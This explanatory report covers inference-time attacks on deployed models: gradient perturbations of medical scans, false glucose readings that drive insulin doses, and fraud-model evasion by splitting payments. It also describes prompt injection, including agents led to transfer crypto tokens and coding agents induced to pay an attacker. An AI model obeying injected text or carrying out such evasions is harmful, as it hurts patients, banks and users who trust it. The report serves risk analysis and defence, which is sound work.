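# Inference-time attacks on automated decisions in healthcare, logistics and finance

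## What an inference-time attack is and which decisions it can reach

An inference-time attack is an attempt to make a deployed machine-learning model reach a wrong decision by controlling its inputs, such as an image, a payment record, a web page or a position signal. "Inference" means running a trained model on new data, and the attacker does not change the model's training or code. Hospitals, banks and delivery firms use such models to sort scans, screen payments and plan routes. Many of these are real-time decisions, meaning that someone or something acts on them too quickly for a person to check them fully first.

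Several other problems resemble inference-time attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, first separates attacks by when they happen. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters examples from which the model learns. Model theft also involves querying a deployed model, but the attacker's aim is to copy it. A privacy attack aims to recover facts about the training data, such as whether it included one patient's record. The taxonomy leaves out ordinary errors, which involve no attacker. In practice errors and attacks are closely related, because in many attacks the attacker finds a mistake that the model would rarely make by chance and then triggers it on demand.

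### The decision path

A wrong output does harm only if a person or system acts on it. The decision path is the chain from the source of the input, through the model and the rule that turns its output into a decision, to the action. Who can write to the input determines which attacks are possible, and that access varies widely.

In a hospital, a model gives each new scan an urgency score, and software sorts the radiologist's reading queue by that score. An attacker who lowers a scan's score delays the diagnosis without making it wrong. Few people can alter the scan: the staff who run the scanner, the suppliers of the software that carries and stores the image, and anyone who has broken into those systems. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris doubt that an intruder would bother with the image, because somebody who can change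 a scan unnoticed could get the same result more easily by changing the patient's record.

A card payment is nearly the reverse case, because the person being checked supplies much of the model's input. The model scores the payment for fraud, and the bank's rule blocks anything above a threshold, say 0.9. The payer chooses the amount, the shop, the time and the delivery address. Other fields, such as the account's past spending, come from the bank's records, and a fraudster can change them only slowly. The attack works only if it brings the score down to the threshold or below, so a drop from 0.92 to 0.88 is enough, but a larger drop from 0.98 to 0.92 is not.

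A delivery van gets its route from a planning program that takes in addresses, traffic speeds and the van's position, and returns an order of stops. Strangers routinely supply some of this input. Traffic speeds come partly from other road users' phones, customers type their own delivery notes, and the van's position is calculated from satellite radio signals that someone with a suitable transmitter can imitate.

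### Kinds of model

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as fraud or no fraud, or urgent or routine, and usually gives each class a score. Its answer changes at a boundary in the space of possible inputs, and the attacker wants to move a particular input across that boundary. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that classifiers and other predictive models still made up most industrial uses of AI.

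A language model takes in text and continues it piece by piece. It has no fixed list of answers, and it receives the operator's instructions in the same stream of text as the documents it is supposed to work on. This makes it useful for reading referral letters or news, but it also means that a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can, for example, describe a scan in words. An attacker can use changed pixels or misleading text against it, possibly both at once.

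An agent is a language model that calls tools or takes actions as well as answering. It may look up an account, place an order or send money. It often shortens the decision path because its output can be the action itself, with no separate rule or person after it.

### Four ways to corrupt an input

The attacks in the following sections work through four mechanisms.

- A perturbation attack makes a small, calculated change to an image, signal or record. In the usual notation, *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *y* the right answer. The attacker looks for an altered input *x′* such that *f(x′) ≠ y*, while the distance between *x′* and *x* stays below some limit *ε*. For images the limit is there to keep the change invisible. For a payment or a network log the harder condition is that the altered record must still be a possible one.
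- Prompt injection places text in a language model's input to change its output. The text may come straight from a user or, in what researchers call the indirect form, sit in a web page, email or file that the model reads later.
- Information injection supplies false but plausible evidence, on which the model acts while following its own rules.
- False data injection feeds fabricated sensor, traffic or position readings to a system that computes from them. The system may do its arithmetic perfectly and still send a van the wrong way.

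Prompt injection and information injection can look alike, since both may arrive as a few sentences of text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of trading agents, distinguishes prompt injection, which targets the model's instructions, from information injection, which targets the evidence the model trusts. A hidden line that orders an agent to pay somebody is prompt injection. A fabricated report that a company's chief executive is under arrest is information injection. It is the kind of input a trading agent should act on, and because it contains no order, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it. Verifiable information on where the report came from and whether anyone altered it, known as its provenance, would expose it.

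### Threat models

Whether an inference-time attack is a danger to a given system depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants (goal), can see (knowledge) and can change (access), and what resources they have (budget).

The goal may be any wrong answer, as for a saboteur who might accept any confusion in a hospital's queue, or a particular one, as for a card thief who needs an approval. Access means the parts of the input that the attacker can alter. Budget covers money, time and the number of attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices. Wang and Saxena give an unusually complete example. Their attacker can only post text on public channels that a trading agent reads. The attacker does not know the agent's model or instructions, cannot touch its code, cannot take over a major news agency and has no capital to move the market directly.

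The largest technical difference between attacks is how much the attacker knows about the model. With full access, called the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how changing each pixel or field would raise or lower the output, then shift each one slightly in the most damaging direction. With access only to the model's answers, called the black-box setting, the attacker has to infer these effects from outside, and *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) describes how. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can make small changes to the input and use the resulting changes in the score to estimate the most useful direction. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start with a heavily distorted input that the model already gets wrong, then reduce the distortion step by step while keeping the answer wrong. An attacker who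 cannot query the target at all can build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the target.

Attacks that use only the model's answers are feasible, but they take more effort than attacks with full access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker could easily send that many to an open online service, but not to a bank that freezes a card after a few odd payments. Attackers also tend to succeed less often when they know less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent with full access. They consider full-access attacks impractical against the average company, unless thieves have already taken the model or the vendor ships it to customers who can take it apart.

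Researchers still study full access because it shows the worst case, including the adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. Results from that setting are better read as an upper bound on what an outsider could achieve than as a forecast.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the decision. Each study defines that change for itself, which makes the rates hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies of attacks on AI systems often make invalid comparisons. They draw a parallel with a drug trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the old one. The two figures can be compared if both cover three years, but not if one covers two years and the other three.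 An attack success rate similarly depends on what counts as success, which targets the attacker tries and the conditions of the test, including whether the study counts single tries or the best of many. Their examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a language model comply with a harmful request, but the reasoning applies equally to a fraud filter.

The definition of success can alone change how effective an attack appears. Wang and Saxena tested agents that buy, sell or hold shares, and counted an attack as successful if the false news changed the agent's decision in any way, including the number of shares. For attacks that aim for a specific class, Zarras et al. describe a stricter measure, the percentage of inputs that end up in that class.

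In a hypothetical case, an attacker tries 100 false posts to make an agent sell a share it would otherwise have held. The agent sells 30 times, buys 40 times and holds 30 times. The attack's success rate is 70 per cent by the any-change rule and 30 per cent by the chosen-target rule. Wang and Saxena defend the any-change rule, arguing that an attacker can profit from any flip by taking a position beforehand. That is fair, though the attacker must then know which way the decision will change. The argument doesn't apply to the card thief, who can benefit from only one outcome.

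### The record outside laboratories

Researchers have demonstrated many more attacks than anyone has documented outside research. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases described in the literature as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most turned out to be academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed to the vendor. In the only case where money was stolen, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check in a government tax system, and invoiced the state for $77 million under other people's names.

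Other confirmed cases also involve identity checks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or held up deepfakes or pictures of others. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how many attempts succeeded. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

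A wig is much cruder than a calculated perturbation, but it fits the definition because it is a false input that causes a wrong decision without any tampering with the model. Criminals seem to use the simplest method that works. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a review of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate evasions, and their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations.

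In April 2013, before language models traded shares, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 share index lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The episode is evidence that a false post can move a market, but it is only indirect evidence about today's agents.

The clearest loss from prompt injection is recent and fairly small. The AI Incident Database dates it to 4 May 2026. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that a Morse code message on the social network X led two AI agents, xAI's Grok and the transaction agent Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the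 wallet had no administrator at xAI and was controlled only by Grok's account on X. Bankr, the company behind the wallet, said that about 80 per cent of the money had been returned.

Wider searches have found many attempts but little proven damage. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the injected text it found came from pranksters, site owners trying to promote themselves or keep AI tools away, and people running experiments. A small number of pages contained unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. However, the archive leaves out most social media, where the Grok attack took place, and Google searched for known phrases, which would miss new ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is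 taking hold in the wild* noted that the security firm Forcepoint published similar evidence in the same week.

By July, attackers were running live campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two that the security firm Zscaler found. One used a fake page of software documentation to instruct coding agents to buy a $3 licence key from the attacker. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models, and four of them paid, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The pages were real attacks, but those payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and the article mentions no losses to victims. Also in July, research teams demonstrated four separate attacks against AI agents within ten days, as *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection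 Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

None of these reports gives a rate, such as attacks per thousand deployed systems, and the web searches do not relate to scans, payment records or position signals. Raff and colleagues judge that banks face a continuous threat because the rewards are high. They think hospitals do not yet seem to suffer such attacks, because ransomware earns criminals more money for less work.

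Some thefts that involve AI also fall outside this record. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an internal AI tool helped them gain control of two developers' systems. But according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), they got in through malware in a sham job test and carried out the theft with stolen credentials. Nothing in that account suggests that a malicious input distorted a model's decision.

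## Small changes to medical images and body signals

A perturbation attack works because a model's output depends on a great many inputs. An attacker who shifts each one in the right direction can change the output a lot, even when each shift is too small for a person to see.

### Why an invisible change can flip a prediction

The effect is clearest in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of a very small scan, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A score above zero means disease. One scan scores −0.3, so the model classes it as healthy. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, but together the 1,000 changes add 0.5. The score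 rises to 0.2, and the model classes the scan as diseased.

More generally, if no input may move by more than *ε*, the most an attacker can add to a linear score is

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights. The sum gets longer as the number of inputs grows, while the change to each input stays the same size. Real images have far more than 1,000 inputs: a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has about 150,000.

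The direction of each move matters much more than its size. If the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically change by about 0.016 (0.0005 × √1,000), roughly a thirtieth as much as when the directions are chosen deliberately. So a model can classify a grainy scan correctly and still misclassify a carefully altered one, and good accuracy on ordinary patients is weak evidence that it would resist an attack.

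Deep neural networks are nonlinear overall but consist largely of linear pieces. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers generally attribute their vulnerability to small changes to those pieces. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions two other explanations: training data are too sparse to determine a model's behaviour across so many dimensions, and some models' errors rise very steeply around particular inputs. These explanations are compatible, and an attacker doesn't need to know which is right.

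### Calculating the change

For a general model the attacker needs something to play the part of the weights. That is the gradient of the loss. The loss, *L(θ, x, y)*, measures how wrong the model's output is for an input *x* whose right answer is *y*, and *θ* stands for the model's internal parameters. Training lowers the loss by adjusting *θ*. The attacker leaves *θ* alone and raises the loss by adding a change *δ* to the input:

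maximise *L(θ, x + δ, y)*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*

The quickest way to get an approximate answer is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L(θ, x, y)*)

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and each pixel then moves by the full *ε* in that direction. On the linear model above, this reproduces the attack exactly. On a nonlinear model, the gradient is accurate only close to the starting point, so one large step may fail.

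Projected gradient descent therefore repeats the calculation with a smaller step, *α*:

*xᵗ⁺¹* = Π(*xᵗ* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L(θ, xᵗ, y)*))

Here *t* counts the rounds. The projection, Π, moves any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back to that limit. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces *y* with that answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the chosen answer. A third well-known method, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for an effective change while penalising large ones.

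All three methods need the gradient, which requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker without that access can estimate the gradient from queries or use a method that doesn't need it. The Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), which appears in several of the glucose studies below, tries sequences of permitted edits, such as raising one reading or replacing another, to find a valid input that produces the wrong output. This approach suits body signals and tabular records, where many altered values would be impossible.

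In a transfer attack, the attacker works on a substitute model and needs no queries to the target. The attack succeeds when both models respond to similar features. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues think medicine is unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. Nearly all the successful published imaging models started from one of a few pretrained networks, so an attacker can guess the design fairly well. Hospitals also take images from standard positions and exposures, so the attacker doesn't have to handle the changes in light and angle that complicate attacks on, for example, a car's camera.

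### Eye, lung and skin classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2018 on three classifiers they built to resemble leading systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard network, further trained on public medical images. The team attacked them with 20 rounds of projected gradient descent. For the transfer test, they calculated the changes on a separately trained network of the same design.

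| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack with full access | Accuracy under attack by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

With full access, the attack reversed every correct answer, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent. The team inspected the changes and judged them invisible. The transfer results were less uniform. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the substitute model had the same design as its target. An outsider who guessed the design correctly would still have made all three classifiers useless.

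*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists other experiments on medical images, whose results varied more widely. One-step attacks on models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays and CT scans cut accuracy by up to 90 per cent for one network and up to 63 per cent for another. On lung-cancer screening images, a one-step attack with full access to the model cut accuracy by 36 per cent, while an attack that changed a single pixel cut it by only 2 to 3 per cent. In a study of mammograms, accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent, but the altered images scored below 0.2 on a similarity index on which identical images score 1. A radiologist would presumably have noticed the changes, so this result is poor evidence that such an attack can go unnoticed.

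### Models that describe scans in words

Vision-language models are harder for an outsider to attack because their designs vary more and their makers often keep them secret. Most have an encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which writes text from those numbers. Attackers commonly use a public encoder as the substitute and look for a small change to the image that greatly changes the encoder's output. If the target's encoder reacts similarly, the language model will describe something that isn't in the image.

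*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines why such changes often fail to transfer between models. Different models rely on different parts of the same picture. The most important fifth of image regions overlapped by only 10 to 16 per cent between pairs of encoders. Regions that match a written description of the picture agreed somewhat better with those a full vision-language model used, so the team concentrated the changes there. They allowed an average change of 8 brightness levels out of 255, with more in those regions. They calculated the changes on three public encoders, without querying the target models. In tests on captions for everyday photographs, the attack succeeded for 80.0 per cent of images on GPT-4o, the oldest of the three targets, 66.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 per cent on GPT-5.4, the newest.

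In a medical case study in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues took 100 chest X-rays, spread evenly over four classes (normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity), and asked GPT-4.1 to act as a radiologist and classify each one. The attack success rate was 61 per cent. In one example, the model correctly reported lung opacity with high confidence before the attack. After the attack, it reported COVID-19, again with high confidence, and supported this with invented findings about the outer and lower parts of the lungs.

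That 61 per cent is hard to interpret because the case study does not give GPT-4.1's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays. In the paper's main tests, an attack on a classification succeeds only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the case study used the same rule, the effect is large. But it describes success only as a misdiagnosis, so the 61 per cent may include mistakes GPT-4.1 would have made anyway. A model guessing at random among four equally common classes would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. The authors also point out that lung opacity and COVID-19 are hard to tell apart even without an attack.

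*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger medical test on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin photographs. The attack, MedFocusLeak, starts with a plausible but false diagnosis and builds a target image around that text. A segmentation program marks the part of the original image that matters for diagnosis. The attack leaves this part untouched and, over 300 rounds, changes ten square patches of background by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The changes make the patches resemble the target image to four public encoders. An extra term in the loss draws the model's attention away from the diseased area and towards the altered background.

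The team tested the altered scans on six models and had a language model rate how far each report departed from the original findings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 for InternVL 8B, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.68 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. Scores were lower for GPT-5 (0.45 to 0.51, depending on the type of image), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.43 to 0.52) and another medical model, MedVLM-R1 (0.35 to 0.44). In the worst examples, models reported a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal and a possible mole as a suspected malignant melanoma.

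These scores measure how misleading the judge found the reports, not the share of wrong diagnoses. According to the paper's text, the attack nearly doubled the best rival's combined score for success and image quality on GPT-5, but the paper's table implies a gain of about a quarter (0.41 against 0.33). For ultrasound, the GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision columns in the table are labelled "predicted", so those figures may not be measurements.

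The claim that the changes are imperceptible is doubtful too. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the quality of the altered images at 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the scan is still usable and 5 means the image is indistinguishable from the original. The two rival attacks they rated scored lower, but 3.5 still suggests that someone reading the scan carefully might notice the changes. Smaller changes would be harder to see but would weaken the attack. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, the score on Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 0.74 to 0.43.

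The two 2026 papers differ on where to put the changes. Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the background transfer poorly, while Ghosh and colleagues relied on the background to avoid disturbing what a doctor would look at. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is unclear how much using the background to avoid notice reduces an attack's success. Together, the papers provide good evidence that invisible or nearly invisible changes can mislead commercial models whose design the attacker doesn't know. They do not give a dependable misdiagnosis rate for the models tested, let alone for the newer models of December 2026.

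### Heart traces and glucose readings

The same mathematics applies to signals from the body, with a series of readings in place of pixels. In 2020 Chen and colleagues published ECGadv, a method for altering electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of the heartbeat, to mislead a system that classifies irregular rhythms. A live trace is harder to attack because the attacker can't calculate a change for heartbeats that haven't happened yet. One possible solution is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any input.

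Attacks on glucose control are a more direct danger, since a false reading can lead to a wrong dose within minutes. People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose, and too much can cause a coma or death. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) studies a system in which a sensor on the body sends readings by Bluetooth to a phone, which passes them to a model in the cloud. The model predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to calculate an insulin dose. The patient injects the dose, or a pump delivers it.

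The researchers assumed an attacker who could alter the sensor readings in transit and read the patient's other data but not change it. The model in the commercial app they had in mind is secret, so they attacked a published model, using recorded data from six patients. They used URET to look for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low.

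The attack's success rate varied by patient. For patients with normal glucose, it ranged from 67.4 to 100 per cent when they were fasting and from 44.2 to 97.9 per cent after meals. For patients whose glucose was already low, and for whom extra insulin is most dangerous, it ranged from 72.4 to 100 per cent when fasting and from 28.0 to 100 per cent after meals.

Unlike the small changes made to images, the false glucose readings could be far from the true ones. They only had to be physically possible, from 125 (or 180 after a meal) to 499 milligrams per decilitre, so a true value of 90 could become 300. A model that predicts from recent readings ought to predict high glucose when it receives high readings, so the high success rates are not very surprising. The attack is closer to false data injection than to an invisible perturbation. A patient with no second measurement to compare may not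 notice it, but a finger-prick test, which the attack could not alter, would reveal the difference.

A follow-up study, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), covered 12 patients and found three who were harder to attack. Two of them had the highest proportions of normal readings in their ordinary records. Twelve patients are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that an average success rate could hide a much greater risk to some patients.

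The follow-up also ranked wrong predictions by danger, giving a weight of 64 to mistaking low glucose for high and a weight of 2 to mistaking normal glucose for low. The team chose these weights without medical specialists, so the ranking is more meaningful than the exact values. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) later applied similar attacks to models that predict sepsis and death in intensive care, mainly to test detectors of abnormal inputs against attackers who did not know about the detectors.

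In both later studies, the patient approves each dose before the pump delivers it. *ROAST* warns that a plausible false reading may look reasonable to a patient who is in a hurry or lacks medical knowledge. Fully automated systems don't require this approval, and insulin cannot be removed from the body once delivered, as *GlucOS* (2024) points out in its design for a secure system. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on a neural network that doses insulin from the last 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values. The attacker looks for changes that make the network repeatedly output doses just under the permitted maximum, which a limit on single doses would not block.

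Attackers may not need such precision. *KnowSafe* (2023) tested artificial-pancreas safety in 17,640 simulations on 20 virtual patients, with disturbances as simple as repeating an old reading or adding a fixed amount to each new one. *GlucOS* considers an attacker with no electronic access who serves the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, so that the sensor would report a true value that the attacker had chosen.

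### Where an attacker could alter the data

An attacker can alter a medical image at several points before it reaches the model, starting when the image is taken. Whoever holds the camera chooses the angle, and rotating an image by a particular amount can change a classifier's answer. An eye doctor could also fix a patterned patch to the lens so that the software classifies every retina as diseased.

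Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues searched for known weaknesses in the hardware that supplies data to 20 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, takes its images from a camera sold with a Windows 7 computer. Windows 7 has known security flaws, and the vendor decided not to fix one of them because it expected most users to upgrade. An intruder could install software on that computer that alters images before IDx-DR receives them. The researchers also found published flaws in some X-ray machines, MRI scanners and endoscope cameras. They did not attack any of the 20 devices, and they note that a flaw in similar equipment or a similar algorithm doesn't prove that a particular product is vulnerable.

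After capture, the image travels over the hospital network to an archive and perhaps to a cloud service. Zhang and colleagues list all of these as places where an attacker could insert a perturbation, but timing limits what the attacker can do at each. If a model reads every scan on arrival, a change made later in the archive cannot affect the reading queue, though it could still mislead a second analysis. To alter scans in transit, the attacker must calculate each perturbation within seconds or use a universal one.

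The last point of attack is the upload to an outside party, such as an insurer. The sender already has the file, has plenty of time to alter it and does not need to break into any system.

For body signals, the weak point is often the wireless link. Some attacks on it work only within Bluetooth range, so the attacker must be an insider or get physically close to the patient. Others start from the patient's phone or internet-connected equipment, and an attacker can carry them out from anywhere.

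### The objection about access

Most of these routes are open to Raff and colleagues' objection that an intruder who can alter a scan could do harm in simpler ways. The people who first warned of attacks on medical images accept much of this objection. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Samuel Finlayson wrote that attacks intended to hurt patients were possible but not very likely. He observed that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than ten years and that few seemed to want to.

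*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) argues that some attackers don't need to break in, because supplying the data is part of their job. American doctors and hospitals send insurers the evidence for their own claims, and many already shape it to get paid, for instance by choosing a billing code for a more expensive service than the one they provided. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. It reports no calculated attack in health care up to that time, but argues that the motive for one already exists.

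The article's main example is an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies it as malignant. A dishonest clinic might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer could catch this by comparing images, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal scans are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic could then perturb the real patient's picture to change the model's classification without altering the identifying features. If it did this only in borderline cases, even an expert reviewer would struggle to show that anything was wrong.

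Other suppliers of data have similar reasons to cheat. If a regulator let software measure the results of a trial, a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment. An insurer could alter images to avoid paying for surgery.

This reply makes the threat plausible for billing and drug trials, but only where software makes the decision from an image. Finlayson conceded in 2019 that he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals, so he called the imaging attack hypothetical. He also expected people to prefer milder methods, since many who would never submit a fake scan might be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several. These methods require no mathematics and are much harder to prosecute than adding calculated noise.

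The objection is also weaker for glucose systems, but for a different reason. If the pump and the cloud server are secure, as Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues assumed, falsifying a sensor reading may be the simplest way left to cause harm. As of January 2024, however, they knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, although security flaws had already led to recalls of several pacemaker models. Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, revealed in 2013 that he had had the wireless function of his heart implant switched off for fear that someone would use it to kill him.

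## Altered records that pass fraud and credit models

A card thief or loan applicant can easily submit a false record to a model, but few false records are usable. A photograph remains valid after a slight change to any pixel, but a payment record that lists the card as half Visa and half Mastercard is invalid, and the bank's software can reject it before the model scores it.

### What an attacker can change in a record

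*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which presents an attack on models of tabular data, divides the restrictions into four kinds. The attacker cannot change some fields at all. Other fields have upper and lower limits. Each field has a type, such as a whole number or one of a fixed list of categories, and some fields depend on others. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, give the example of a loan's monthly instalment, which follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

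instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. An attacker who lowers the amount to 9,000 must also lower the instalment to about 299, or the record will be inconsistent.

Fraud models also use features that the bank computes from an account's history, such as the number of payments in the past day. The attacker may not know these features and can influence them only by making payments. In 2020, Carminati, Santini and colleagues pointed out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that the usual methods for attacking image models therefore don't work here. Those methods would calculate ideal totals and averages, but there may be no real payment that produces them.

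An attack on an image usually fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. With a payment it makes more sense to fix the result, because the attacker only has to reach the threshold, and to look for the lowest cost:

minimise *c(x, x′)*, subject to *s(x′)* ≤ *τ* and *x′* ∈ *F(x)*

Here *s* is the model's score and *τ* is the threshold above which the bank blocks the payment. *F(x)* is the set of valid records that the attacker could produce in place of *x*, and *c* is the cost of doing so in money, time and stolen cards. The attack is worthwhile only if *c* is less than the attacker expects to gain. Experiments rarely measure this cost in money. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, limit how far each field can move on a standardised scale and leave a budget based on the attacker's real costs to future work.

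### Splitting a payment of 900

Suppose a bank's fraud model scores each payment as 0.2 + 0.0008 × the amount, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.9. A thief tries to spend 900 on a stolen card, but the payment scores 0.92 and is blocked. If the thief splits it into three payments of 300, each scores 0.44 and passes. The bank then adds a feature that raises the score by 0.25 for each earlier payment on the card in the past 24 hours.

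| Payment | Score from the amount alone | Score with the count added |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of 900 | 0.92, blocked | 0.92, blocked |
| First payment of 300 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Second payment of 300 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Third payment of 300 | 0.44 | 0.94, blocked |

The thief now gets 600 instead of 900. But the count does not stop every split. Two payments of 450 score 0.56 and 0.81, and both pass. Scoring the day's running total instead of the single amount would work better here, because the payment that brings the total to 900 scores 0.92 however the thief divides the money. The thief still keeps whatever went through earlier, and the bank will also block an honest customer who spends 900 in a day.

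To get the rest, the thief can wait a day or use another card. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) describes similar options in a theoretical model where money launderers infer the threshold from which accounts get frozen. They can split transfers, change the timing, use different intermediary accounts or replace an account. Each option costs more the further it departs from their preferred plan. Banks can raise these costs by counting payments over several periods and grouping them in several ways. The features that Carminati and colleagues tested cover periods from an hour to 30 days, and some group payments by recipient or internet address.

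Splitting can help in another way if the threshold itself depends on the amount. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. In their simplified analysis, passing an order of value *v* is the more profitable choice if the probability of fraud is below

1 − (*v·d* − *k*) / (*v*·(*m* + *d*) + *g*)

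where *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the value lost in a fraud, *k* the cost of an investigation and *g* the cost of annoying an honest customer. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9, 10 and 20, an order of 900 passes if the probability of fraud is below 13 per cent. For an order of 300, the limit is 19 per cent. A thief who splits the order gets a lower score and a more lenient threshold.

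### Experiments that require valid records

A model can look safe or vulnerable depending on how researchers handle the restrictions. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. They assumed full access to the model and used a test set of about 26,800 loans. When they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 valid records changed the model's prediction. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, the average rose to 2,071.0. When they also froze the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, it rose to 2,832.3.

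The attack did better with fewer fields to change, probably just because freezing the fields stopped it from creating contradictions, such as more open accounts than accounts in total. The total number of changed predictions, valid or not, was almost the same in the last two tests.

The same restriction had the opposite effect on a set of online card payments. Repairing the categories during the attack raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, and freezing the fields the attacker could not change cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on whether the fields that predict fraud are ones the attacker can change. A bank could therefore underestimate the risk to its model by discarding invalid records only after the attack, or overestimate it by letting the simulated attacker edit every field.

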